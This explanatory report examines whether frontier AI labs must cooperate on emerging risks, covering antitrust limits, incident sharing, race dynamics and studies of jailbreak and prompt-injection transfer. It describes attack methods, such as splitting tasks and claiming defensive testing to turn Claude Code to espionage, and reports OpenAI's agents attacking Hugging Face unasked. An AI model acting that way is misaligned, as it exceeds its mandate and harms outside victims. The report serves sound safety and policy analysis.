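# Industry cooperation on emerging AI risks, and whether a single lab can manage them alone

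## What cooperation between AI labs can mean

Cooperation between AI labs is any arrangement in which companies that compete to build advanced AI work together to reduce its dangers. It can be as small as warning a rival about a hacker's account or as large as agreeing to stop training new models. The labs are frontier developers, meaning companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In May 2026 six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-supported non-profit that works on risks to public safety and national security. Neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any Chinese developer was a member.

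Most of the leading US models are closed-weight, which means customers can use them only through the developer's own service. The developer can therefore monitor requests, refuse some of them and ban accounts. Measures like these, which keep people from misusing a model or the model from acting harmfully, are called safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own machines, so nobody can monitor its use in the same way.

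### What makes a risk "emerging"

AI labs can't estimate the dangers that worry them most the way a bank estimates next year's card fraud, from decades of losses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes these dangers as ranging from biological and cyber misuse to autonomous action by models and loss of human control. Some have happened a handful of times and the worst have never happened, so labs have too few cases to calculate a rate.

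The technology also changes faster than anyone can collect data about it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has found that the length of software task an AI system can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) contrasts that figure with the slower pace of safety research and regulation. At the rate METR found, a safeguard that a lab designed around one model would, eight months later, be applied to a model that can complete tasks four times as long. Lessons from last year's incidents may not apply to newer models.

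Early evidence of a risk also tends to be held by one lab. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. These were the most notable and novel cases it had found, and it found them because the people behind them were using its model, Claude. Another lab would have had no trace of these operations in its logs unless the same people had tried its models too. Anthropic writes that it passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", so Anthropic decides what to share.

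Evidence of a problem sometimes lies outside the developer's logs. A deployer, a customer that builds a lab's model into its own product or work, may notice odd behaviour in its systems before the lab does. The problem can also harm an outsider. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) mentions an episode in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

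### Four levels of cooperation

Labs can cooperate on emerging AI risks at four levels, which differ mainly in how much of its independence each company gives up: sharing threat signals, adopting common tests and standards, taking joint countermeasures against an attacker, and coordinating delays.

The legal risk also differs. Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors, and conduct by dominant firms, that harm competition. The most relevant US rule here is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes the two standards that courts usually apply. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up a market, as illegal "per se", whatever the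 companies' reasons.

A threat signal is a piece of evidence that someone is attacking or misusing a model, such as a suspicious account, a network address or a pattern of requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives an early example. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks and OpenAI had published reports on threats it had seen, and the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms. At this level, companies share only evidence. Each recipient decides for itself whether to ban an account, change a filter or ignore the warning, so the companies agree on nothing about how they will compete. The legal danger is that they might share commercial information along with the warning. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, mentions projected release dates and pricing plans, which could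 help rivals coordinate even without a formal deal.

Labs that adopt common tests and standards agree on how to measure danger, and perhaps also on how much safety is enough. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal evaluations on the other's public models. Felstead considers the restriction to public models a weakness. Customers already have those models, so a tester who finds a flaw can help repair it but can't hold back the release. Felstead thinks this kind of testing is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. Standards probably need more care than tests, because a standard that established labs write for themselves can keep newcomers out. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a poll of antitrust experts, pointed to a long history of industries justifying anticompetitive standards on safety grounds.

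In joint countermeasures, labs act together against the same attacker. The clearest case so far concerns adversarial distillation, which is the training of a rival model on another company's model outputs, against that company's terms. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, cites Bloomberg's report, published in April 2026, that three labs (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) were using the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) to exchange information that helps them detect it. This is close to ordinary sharing of threat signals, since the labs are exchanging evidence to detect attacks. An agreement to cut off the same accounts would go further and be harder to defend in court, because a joint refusal to serve someone looks like a group boycott, a familiar antitrust offence. The target may well be a competitor, in which case the refusal would serve both the labs' commercial interest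 and their safety interest, and an outsider would have trouble telling which one motivated it.

Coordinated delay is an agreement among labs to delay or slow the development or release of models. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) gives the most detailed design. In this design, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers are told and stop work on similar models. Researchers then study the capability and put precautions in place, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

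The same scheme carries very different legal risks depending on what holds it together, and Felstead goes through the four versions that Alaga and Schuett propose:

| What makes the labs pause | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's assessment |
| --- | --- |
| Public pressure; each lab decides alone | Little, because there is no agreement |
| A contract between the labs | High; a court could treat it as a per se illegal limit on output |
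| Separate contracts with one shared auditor, whose findings trigger the pauses | Easier to defend, though one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work |
| A law or regulation | None for pauses that the law requires |

Nobody has publicly put the scheme into practice. But a September 2026 lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

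### Why "should labs cooperate?" has no single answer

The number of labs needed also depends on the level of cooperation. A threat signal helps whoever receives it, even if only two companies take part, but a delay is worth little unless nearly every frontier lab joins. Anthropic has conceded, in a passage Felstead quotes, that a pause by one lab alone "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation it wants. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 lab employees, likewise describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down unilaterally. Felstead concludes that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry and is also the one most likely to break antitrust law. The claim about its value is contestable because it assumes that slowing down is a good idea, whereas few people object to a lab warning its rivals about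 a hacker.

Statements about cooperation are easy to misread when they don't specify the level of cooperation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for common safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Days later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that his company did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). They can both be right, because a lab can do a great deal of safety work without an agreement with a rival, but a shared limit on the rate of progress requires one.

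The same caution applies to expert opinion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its contributors only about competing firms agreeing to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw some use in guidance from the enforcement agencies. Their answers apply to coordinated delay, not to sharing threat signals. Miller, writing from a law firm's perspective in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing routes, which offer different degrees of protection, already give labs more room for collective safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

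### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum devoted its May 2026 issue brief to distinguishing "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response", terms that people often use interchangeably.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight by an authority | Containing the damage and repairing it |
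| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | Usually one way, from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Who takes part | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Suppose a lab catches a user who has found a new jailbreak and is using it to write malware. Closing the account and fixing the filter is incident response. Voluntarily sending the jailbreak to other labs so they can check their own models is information sharing. If the event meets a law's definition of an incident, the lab must also notify the authority named in that law, which is incident reporting. Companies can also report voluntarily, but they usually do so because the law requires it. Of these activities, only information sharing is inherently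 cooperation between labs. Incident response stays mostly inside the affected company, though it becomes a joint countermeasure if several labs respond together.

The Frontier Model Forum gives practical reasons for keeping the three apart. If a company's participation in a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report, its lawyers will advise it to share less. Near misses and odd signals often fall below any sensible threshold for a formal report but are still worth sharing, so they belong in the voluntary channel. Short reporting deadlines can produce unreliable reports when companies are expected to have already found the root cause. A law that obliges companies to report does not by itself give anyone the staff or procedures to act on the reports.

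These points are sensible, but the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) are also the companies that would have to file the reports, and they benefit from narrow definitions of an incident. A regulator might accept the distinction and still want to hear about near misses. Voluntary sharing through the FMF does not replace reporting to a regulator. At a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, the FMF stated that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting, so telling the FMF about a problem does not notify the government.

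### Dates

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in a joint statement on 26 July 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), and its members had signed an information-sharing agreement by March 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic asked for the option of a pause, while OpenAI wanted governments to set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Hugging Face break-in and the employees' statement followed in July. In August, more than 100 companies issued an open letter on AI cyberattacks, covered in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026). Amodei's essay and the antitrust lawsuit came in September. That same month OpenAI confirmed plans for a shared standards body, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority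 for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) later gave the body's tentative name.

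## The case that no lab can manage these risks alone

The case for cooperation has four premises: evidence of a danger is scattered across companies, models from different companies share weaknesses, an attacker can go to whichever company protects its model least, and rivalry pushes each company to cut its testing short. Advocates tend to present these premises together, but they support different levels of cooperation, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

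### The September 2026 call

The best-known statement of the case comes from Amodei, the head of a lab. He had long argued for what he calls a "race to the top", in which labs compete on safety as well as performance. In September 2026 he wrote that the industry also had to improve models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

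Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Second, labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, though he was not asking anyone to stop training models. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but Amodei wrote that the second "requires industry-wide coordination". He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided labs spent it on alignment, which means getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend.

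Rivals replied within hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details "need working through". According to ABC News, Altman also called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

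Some of this agreement predated the essay. Three days after the essay appeared, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared the talks to airlines' cooperation on safety. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three labs had also been discussing a standards body before Amodei published the essay.

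Amodei, Hassabis and Altman did not agree on who should be in charge. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the proposals they had made by July. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground a plane. Hassabis preferred a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Altman's model was the International Atomic Energy Agency. OpenAI wrote in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". That clearly rejects a single lab deciding alone, but OpenAI wanted democratic governments to make these decisions, rather than labs by agreement among themselves.

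These statements should count for more than the usual corporate pledge because slowing down would cost the speakers money. OpenAI put off going public in 2026, and Altman gave the amount of safety work still to do as a reason. But established companies can also gain from rules that newcomers find hard to meet. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and wrote that if they didn't, people would know the call was a bid for "regulatory capture". Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. The agreement among the four chief executives also doesn't show that the premises behind their conclusion are true.

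### Evidence is scattered

In a hypothetical case, three labs each set an alarm to sound when one user sends more than 5,000 suspicious requests in a month. An attacker who needs 9,000 requests sends 3,000 to each lab, and no alarm sounds. If the labs pooled their records, they would count 9,000 requests from one source, which is above the limit.

A lab could catch this attacker alone by lowering its alarm to 2,500 requests. But it would also flag many more innocent users, such as security researchers, and the attacker could avoid the new alarm by opening an account at a fourth lab and sending 2,250 requests to each. Pooling records helps only if the labs share enough information to tell that the accounts belong together. If the attacker uses a different name, payment card and network address at each lab, the pooled records show three customers with 3,000 requests each, and the labs can't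 link them unless the requests themselves follow a recognisable pattern.

The example shows that an attack of this kind is possible, but not how common such attacks are. The labs would struggle to find that out separately, because a lab that detected no attack has nothing to report.

Accidents give the premise firmer support. Amodei wrote that incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He thought every frontier company should behave as if the break-in had happened to it. A company can only do that if it knows what went wrong. Felstead argues for sharing incidents and near misses so that other labs can avoid repeating the mistake. He also argues for labs testing each other's models, because a lab's own tests may have blind spots that a rival's tests don't. The lab can't find these blind spots by reading its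 own logs more carefully.

All this supports sharing threat signals and incident details, but not coordinated delay. A lab that receives a warning about an account or a faulty training setup can act on it the same day, and neither that lab nor the one that sent the warning has to pause work on its next model.

### Weaknesses are shared, but unevenly

A jailbreak found at one lab matters to the others only if it also works on their models, which researchers call transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes an early experiment on models that are now long out of date. An automated system had produced jailbreaks against two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. Those jailbreaks also worked more than 45 per cent of the time on GPT-4 and Claude-1, and more than 85 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5.

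Newer results are more mixed. *SoK* (2026), a review of how well models withstand jailbreaks, tested prompts made for one model on others. Even the most transferable method succeeded only about 43 per cent of the time on average, although a patient attacker can keep trying.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied what makes a jailbreak that works on one model likely to work on another. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,329 adversarial inputs, made by applying 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. Each model answered each input ten times, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A jailbreak's strength on a model was the average of its ten scores. They then checked whether jailbreaks that were strong on one model also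 got at least one answer scoring above 0.5 from a second model.

The researchers separately measured how alike two models were, using ordinary prompts unrelated to safety. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts that each model represented internally as most similar to it, then counted how many of those the two models had in common. When two models were very alike, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good guide to its success on the other. When they were less alike, the results varied widely. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The study supports the idea of shared weaknesses only among open-weight models, and it doesn't establish how alike the leading closed-weight models are.

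Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, did test closed-weight models, though with a different kind of attack, called prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in something the model will read while working for somebody else, such as a web page or an email. The researchers gave AI agents ordinary tasks on existing copies of six popular websites and tested 630 combinations of task and attack. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the planted button or link. The success rate was 13 per cent against GPT-5 and 43 per cent against DeepSeek-R1, with an average of 25 per cent across six models.

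Attacks transferred more readily from stronger models to weaker ones than the reverse. Attacks that beat GPT-5, the most resistant of the six models, worked on the others 82.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 per cent for attacks that beat DeepSeek-R1. The researchers conclude that attacks that defeat the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that defeat weaker ones.

Part of that gap arises because far more attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 (about 270) than against GPT-5 (about 80), so no more than about 30 per cent of the attacks that beat DeepSeek-R1 could also have beaten GPT-5. The 39.1 per cent figure is also better than it looks, because only about 21 per cent of all the attacks succeeded against the other five models on average. An attack that had beaten DeepSeek-R1 was therefore nearly twice as likely as an average attack to beat another model. Weaknesses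 overlapped in both directions, but a warning from the lab with the strongest model was much more useful.

Public contests also suggest that attacks can transfer between different labs' models, though not always. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 frontier models across 41 scenarios. About 3 per cent of the attempts succeeded, from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some general strategies worked across several model families and in 21 of the scenarios. But the organisers also released 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen, an open-weight model, and failed on every closed-weight model. They may have chosen these attacks because they were safer to publish, so the 95 don't show how often attacks fail to transfer.

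*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which attack success rates were near 100 per cent across many models. This does not prove that the models share weaknesses, because a different attack could have worked on each one. If so, a lab would gain little from hearing about the attacks that worked on a rival's model.

The evidence gives labs good reason to share jailbreaks and injections, especially those that beat the best-defended models, and to run common tests. Some labs already run common tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recurring public contest on prompt injection that the security company Gray Swan built with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and government institutes from the UK and US. Gray Swan ran it six times between late 2025 and August 2026. But because attacks transfer one way, the lab with the strongest model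 gives the most useful warnings and gets the least useful ones back, which allows free riding.

### The weakest provider sets the level of protection

Suppose that five labs offer models of equal ability, and that their safeguards block 99, 99, 99, 95 and 60 per cent of attempts at misuse. An attacker who picks a lab at random succeeds 9.6 per cent of the time. An attacker who knows which lab is weakest goes there and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The figures are invented, but they make it easy to see which improvements help:

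| | Blocked by each lab (%) | Attacker picks at random | Attacker picks the weakest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 99, 99, 99, 95, 60 | 9.6% succeed | 40% succeed |
| One of the best labs improves to 99.9 | 99.9, 99, 99, 95, 60 | 9.4% succeed | 40% succeed |
| The weakest lab improves to 95 | 99, 99, 99, 95, 95 | 2.6% succeed | 5% succeed |

Even if the best lab cuts its failures by nine tenths, an attacker who can choose between labs can still use the weakest one. Repeated attempts widen the gap between labs. If each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three tries at the weakest lab, but would need 69 tries for an even chance at a lab that blocks 99 per cent of attempts. Banning accounts quickly can stop an attacker long before the 69th try, but may not prevent the third.

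This premise supports common standards most directly, because only a minimum that applies to all five labs brings the 40 per cent down. Sharing threat signals helps if the weakest lab lacks information, but does little if that lab has the information and doesn't spend money to act on it. The premise only slightly supports delay, because if the weakest lab can't meet the standard in time, only that lab has a reason to hold back its model.

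The arithmetic depends on the models being equally capable, and they usually aren't. Suppose the lab with the weakest safeguards has a model that can do only a tenth of what the attacker wants, while the other labs' models can do all of it. Its safeguards let through 40 per cent of attempts, so the attacker succeeds there 4 per cent of the time. At the lab that blocks 95 per cent of attempts, the attacker succeeds 5 per cent of the time, which makes the better-protected lab the more attractive target. A small developer with poor safeguards may therefore matter less than the premise suggests, at least until its model catches up.

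This argument also assumes that the attacker chooses the model. Someone who wants help writing malware can open an account anywhere, but in a prompt injection attack the victim has already chosen the model. In the experiment by Korgul and colleagues, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 13 per cent of the time, and a company whose agents ran on GPT-5 would face that rate however badly DeepSeek-R1 did. For that company, improving the best lab's model is well worth doing, and the lab can do it alone.

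Open-weight models are the biggest problem for this premise, because users can remove their refusals. If an open-weight model is good enough for an attacker's purpose, an agreement among closed-weight labs does not lower the attacker's chances. The labs' common standard protects only against misuse that requires a more capable model than the best open-weight one. As open-weight models improve, that range of misuse shrinks unless the labs keep raising their own models' capabilities.

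### Rivalry shortens testing

The idea predates the current models. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described the race to the bottom on safety as a "collective action problem". In a passage that Felstead quotes, they explain that everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes defecting is in its own interest.

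A simple game shows how this can happen between two labs that both care about safety. Each lab can test its new model fully or release it early. They split a market worth 10 points, 5–5 if they release at the same time and 8–2 in favor of the first if one releases before the other. Each lab loses 2 points for every under-tested release, whichever lab made it, through accidents and lost public trust.

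| | Lab B tests fully | Lab B releases early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Lab A tests fully** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **Lab A releases early** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If Lab B tests, Lab A gets 6 points by releasing early and 5 by testing. If Lab B releases early, Lab A gets 1 point by doing the same and 0 by testing. Lab A does better by releasing early in both cases, and so does Lab B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the labs end up with 1 point each when they could have had 5 each by both testing.

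The result depends on the numbers. Releasing early gains a lab 3 points of market share, or prevents it from losing 3, while the harm to that lab is only 2. If the harm were 4, both labs would test fully without any agreement. The premise therefore holds only if a lab bears too little of the harm from its own haste to be deterred. That seems plausible for a catastrophe, where most of the victims would be outsiders, but less so for an embarrassing fault that drives away customers.

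People inside the labs report the pressure. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Felstead also quotes a second researcher, who left OpenAI a few months later and warned that even if one lab wants to be responsible, "others can still cut corners to catch up". The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatories, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, because "the world lacks" them. These accounts are good evidence that the pressure exists, but they don't show how many weeks of testing a lab gives up because of it.

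Labs can escape the dilemma because they release models repeatedly. Suppose each lab tests fully until the other cheats by releasing early, then releases early itself in every later round. A lab that cheats gains 1 point now (6 instead of 5) and loses 4 points in every later round (1 instead of 5). With these payoffs, testing fully is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least one in five.

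This works badly if rivals are slow to notice. A lab whose shortened tests go undetected for three releases gains its extra point three times before the losses begin. It also works badly near the end of a race. If a lab believes that its next model could automate AI research and put it permanently ahead, rivals may have no later round in which to punish it. OpenAI raised a similar concern in its Charter, about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The company promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to general human-level AI first. But as Felstead notes, the Charter has no measurable criteria for when this promise would apply.

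Outside evaluators would let each lab verify whether the other is really testing. Under Amodei's plan, they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators.

In the game as it stands, played once, Lab A still prefers to release early even when it is certain that Lab B is testing. Karpf's objection is similar. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Karpf replied that those supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. The game supports his point, since any penalty over 1 point for releasing early would make full testing the better choice whatever the rival did.

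But the labs may be playing a different game. An article in Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer that expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other frontier developers did so "in a verifiable manner". A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would instead overtake the others once they slowed down. The developer's statement makes sense if being the only lab to release early is worse than in the first table, perhaps because that lab takes all the blame. If a lab that releases early alone loses 4 points instead of 2, and nothing else changes, Lab A gets 4 by releasing early while Lab B tests, so it would rather test too and get 5. If Lab B releases early, Lab A still prefers to do the same. Each lab wants to match the other, and testing is the better choice for a lab that thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to test. In this game, verification could be enough to get both labs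 to test, without any penalty.

Outsiders can't easily tell which game is closer to the truth, because a lab that planned to overtake its rivals would have good reason to make the same public promise. This uncertainty is one argument for starting with evaluators, which are useful in both games, and for not relying on them alone.

**Moving first.** Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a lab can act before the others agree. He proposes that one lab stop its capability research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if nobody follows. In the first game, a lab that tries this while its rival keeps releasing early loses 1 point for a round. If the rival then joins in, both gain 4 points in each later round, so even with only one more round to come, the attempt is worth making if the chance of the rival joining is above one in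 four. Irving also doubts that a conditional promise is easier to get from a company than a pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing. His plan still needs the others to follow eventually, but it weakens the claim that they must all sign an agreement first.

Amodei gives another reason to think rivalry can do some good. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, and he concedes that leading the field also speeds it up. Still, competition for staff could plausibly improve practices that recruits can see. It is less likely to keep a lab from cutting the last three weeks of testing on an unreleased model, because recruits can't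 see that testing.

Rivalry is the only one of the four premises that gives coordinated delay real support, and only up to a point. Amodei writes in his September essay, as quoted by Berkowitz, that US companies' lead over authoritarian states limits how far democracies can slow down. If that lead were eight months, American labs could together spend up to eight months on extra testing before a Chinese developer outside the agreement caught up. Amodei's third step, an agreement with China, is meant to remove that limit.

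## Two opposing views: separate labs in competition, or duties set by government

Some critics don't want labs to manage shared risks through agreements with one another. One camp would leave each lab to protect its own models and would rely on customers, courts and rivals to punish carelessness. The other would have government set the labs' duties and fine those that neglect them. Both camps can accept that attackers move between providers and that competition shortens testing. The first thinks joint rules would make matters worse, while the second expects labs to drop voluntary rules once they become expensive.

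### What one lab can do

A closed-weight developer can take most protective measures without anyone else's agreement, starting before a customer gets access. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations that wanted API access to some of its most advanced models to verify themselves with a government-issued ID. A lab can also release a model in stages, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations under Project Glasswing.

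Once a model is in use, the lab can filter its inputs and outputs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained two models to do this, one to screen users' requests and one to screen the answers. They generated the training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In a test with 10,000 automated jailbreak attempts, 86 per cent succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4 per cent against the protected one. The protected model's refusal rate on ordinary traffic was 0.38 percentage points higher, and it needed about 24 per cent more computing power.

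Anthropic also offered 183 outsiders up to $15,000 to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that would get past the filters and make the model answer a whole set of forbidden questions. Nobody found one for an early version of the system in more than 3,000 hours. In a public trial of a revised version in February 2025, four of 339 participants passed all eight levels, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The model is long out of date, but one company designed, tested and repaired the defence without any agreement with a rival.

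Each measure has limits that the lab can't remove alone:

| Measure | What it does | Where it falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Flags suspicious requests | Covers only the lab's own traffic |
| Account bans | Ends a user's access | The user can go to another lab |
| Identity checks | Makes new accounts harder to open | Attackers can borrow or steal identities |
| Staged release | Gives defenders a head start | A rival may release a similar model to everyone |
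| Rewards for reported flaws | Pays outsiders to find weaknesses | The finder may tell only the lab that pays |
| Public threat reports | Warn everyone at once | Come after the event and leave out details that would help attackers |

Two cases from 2025 show what these measures can achieve. In mid-September Anthropic noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its programming agent. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which was using the agent to try to break into about 30 organisations. The operators split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.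 In the ten days after it noticed the activity, the company worked out the operation's extent, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified the authorities and the affected organisations.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes the other case. A criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and then threatened to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a new filter to detect similar behaviour.

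Anthropic found both operations and cut off their access to Claude without needing another lab's help. But by the time it acted, the criminal already had 17 victims and the espionage group had got into a small number of its targets. A ban also stops only the use of one company's model. The espionage group relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools that anyone can get, so it could have connected them to a different model the next day. Anthropic can't tell from its logs whether it did. Published cases also can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because a lab can't count the operations it missed.

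### Common safeguards can fail together

Supporters of separate action argue that if all the labs adopt the same safeguard, one mistake exposes all of them. This happened with ordinary software on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update to a CrowdStrike security product crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Organisations that used a different product kept working.

Whether the same reasoning applies to AI labs depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose five labs each have a filter that misses 5 per cent of new kinds of attack. The labs can build their filters separately, so that the filters fail independently, or they can all use the same one.

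| | Five independent filters | One shared filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that an attack works at one lab or more | 22.6% | 5% |
| Chance that it works at all five | About 1 in 3 million | 5% |
| Average number of labs it beats | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Someone who wants help making a weapon needs only one lab. Independent filters give that person five chances to find a gap, making them more than four times as likely to find one as with the shared filter. The shared filter is the worse defence against an attack that does more damage the more labs it beats. For example, if hidden text on a popular website can take over AI agents, and all five labs' agents visit the site, the shared filter creates a 5 per cent chance that every agent fails together.

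Real safeguards fall somewhere between the two columns. Labs that work separately don't get the full benefit of the left-hand column, because their models already make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study used ordinary questions, not attacks, but its result fits the evidence that jailbreaks often transfer between models.

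Advocates of pooling can also reply that labs can share evidence without sharing a filter. If one lab sends a new jailbreak to four others, they can fix the weakness in four different ways. A common standard can set the result, such as blocking 95 per cent of attempts in an agreed test, and let each company choose its method. This reply is more convincing for threat signals than for tests, because labs that prepare for the same test may neglect the same dangers. To counter this, the testers would have to keep changing the attacks and withhold some from the labs.

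### Rules that favour established companies

A rule that costs every company $5 million a year is a minor expense for a large lab but may put a start-up out of business. Large labs also have the staff to sit on the committees that write industry standards, so they can shape the rules around what they already do.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, makes a version of this objection in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice enforce US antitrust law and were considering new guidance on collaboration between competitors. The firm writes that unclear rules hurt small companies most, because a large company can pay lawyers to examine each proposed collaboration, while a start-up may give up the idea. It opposes any guidance that would let established companies abuse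 the standard-setting process to exclude smaller ones.

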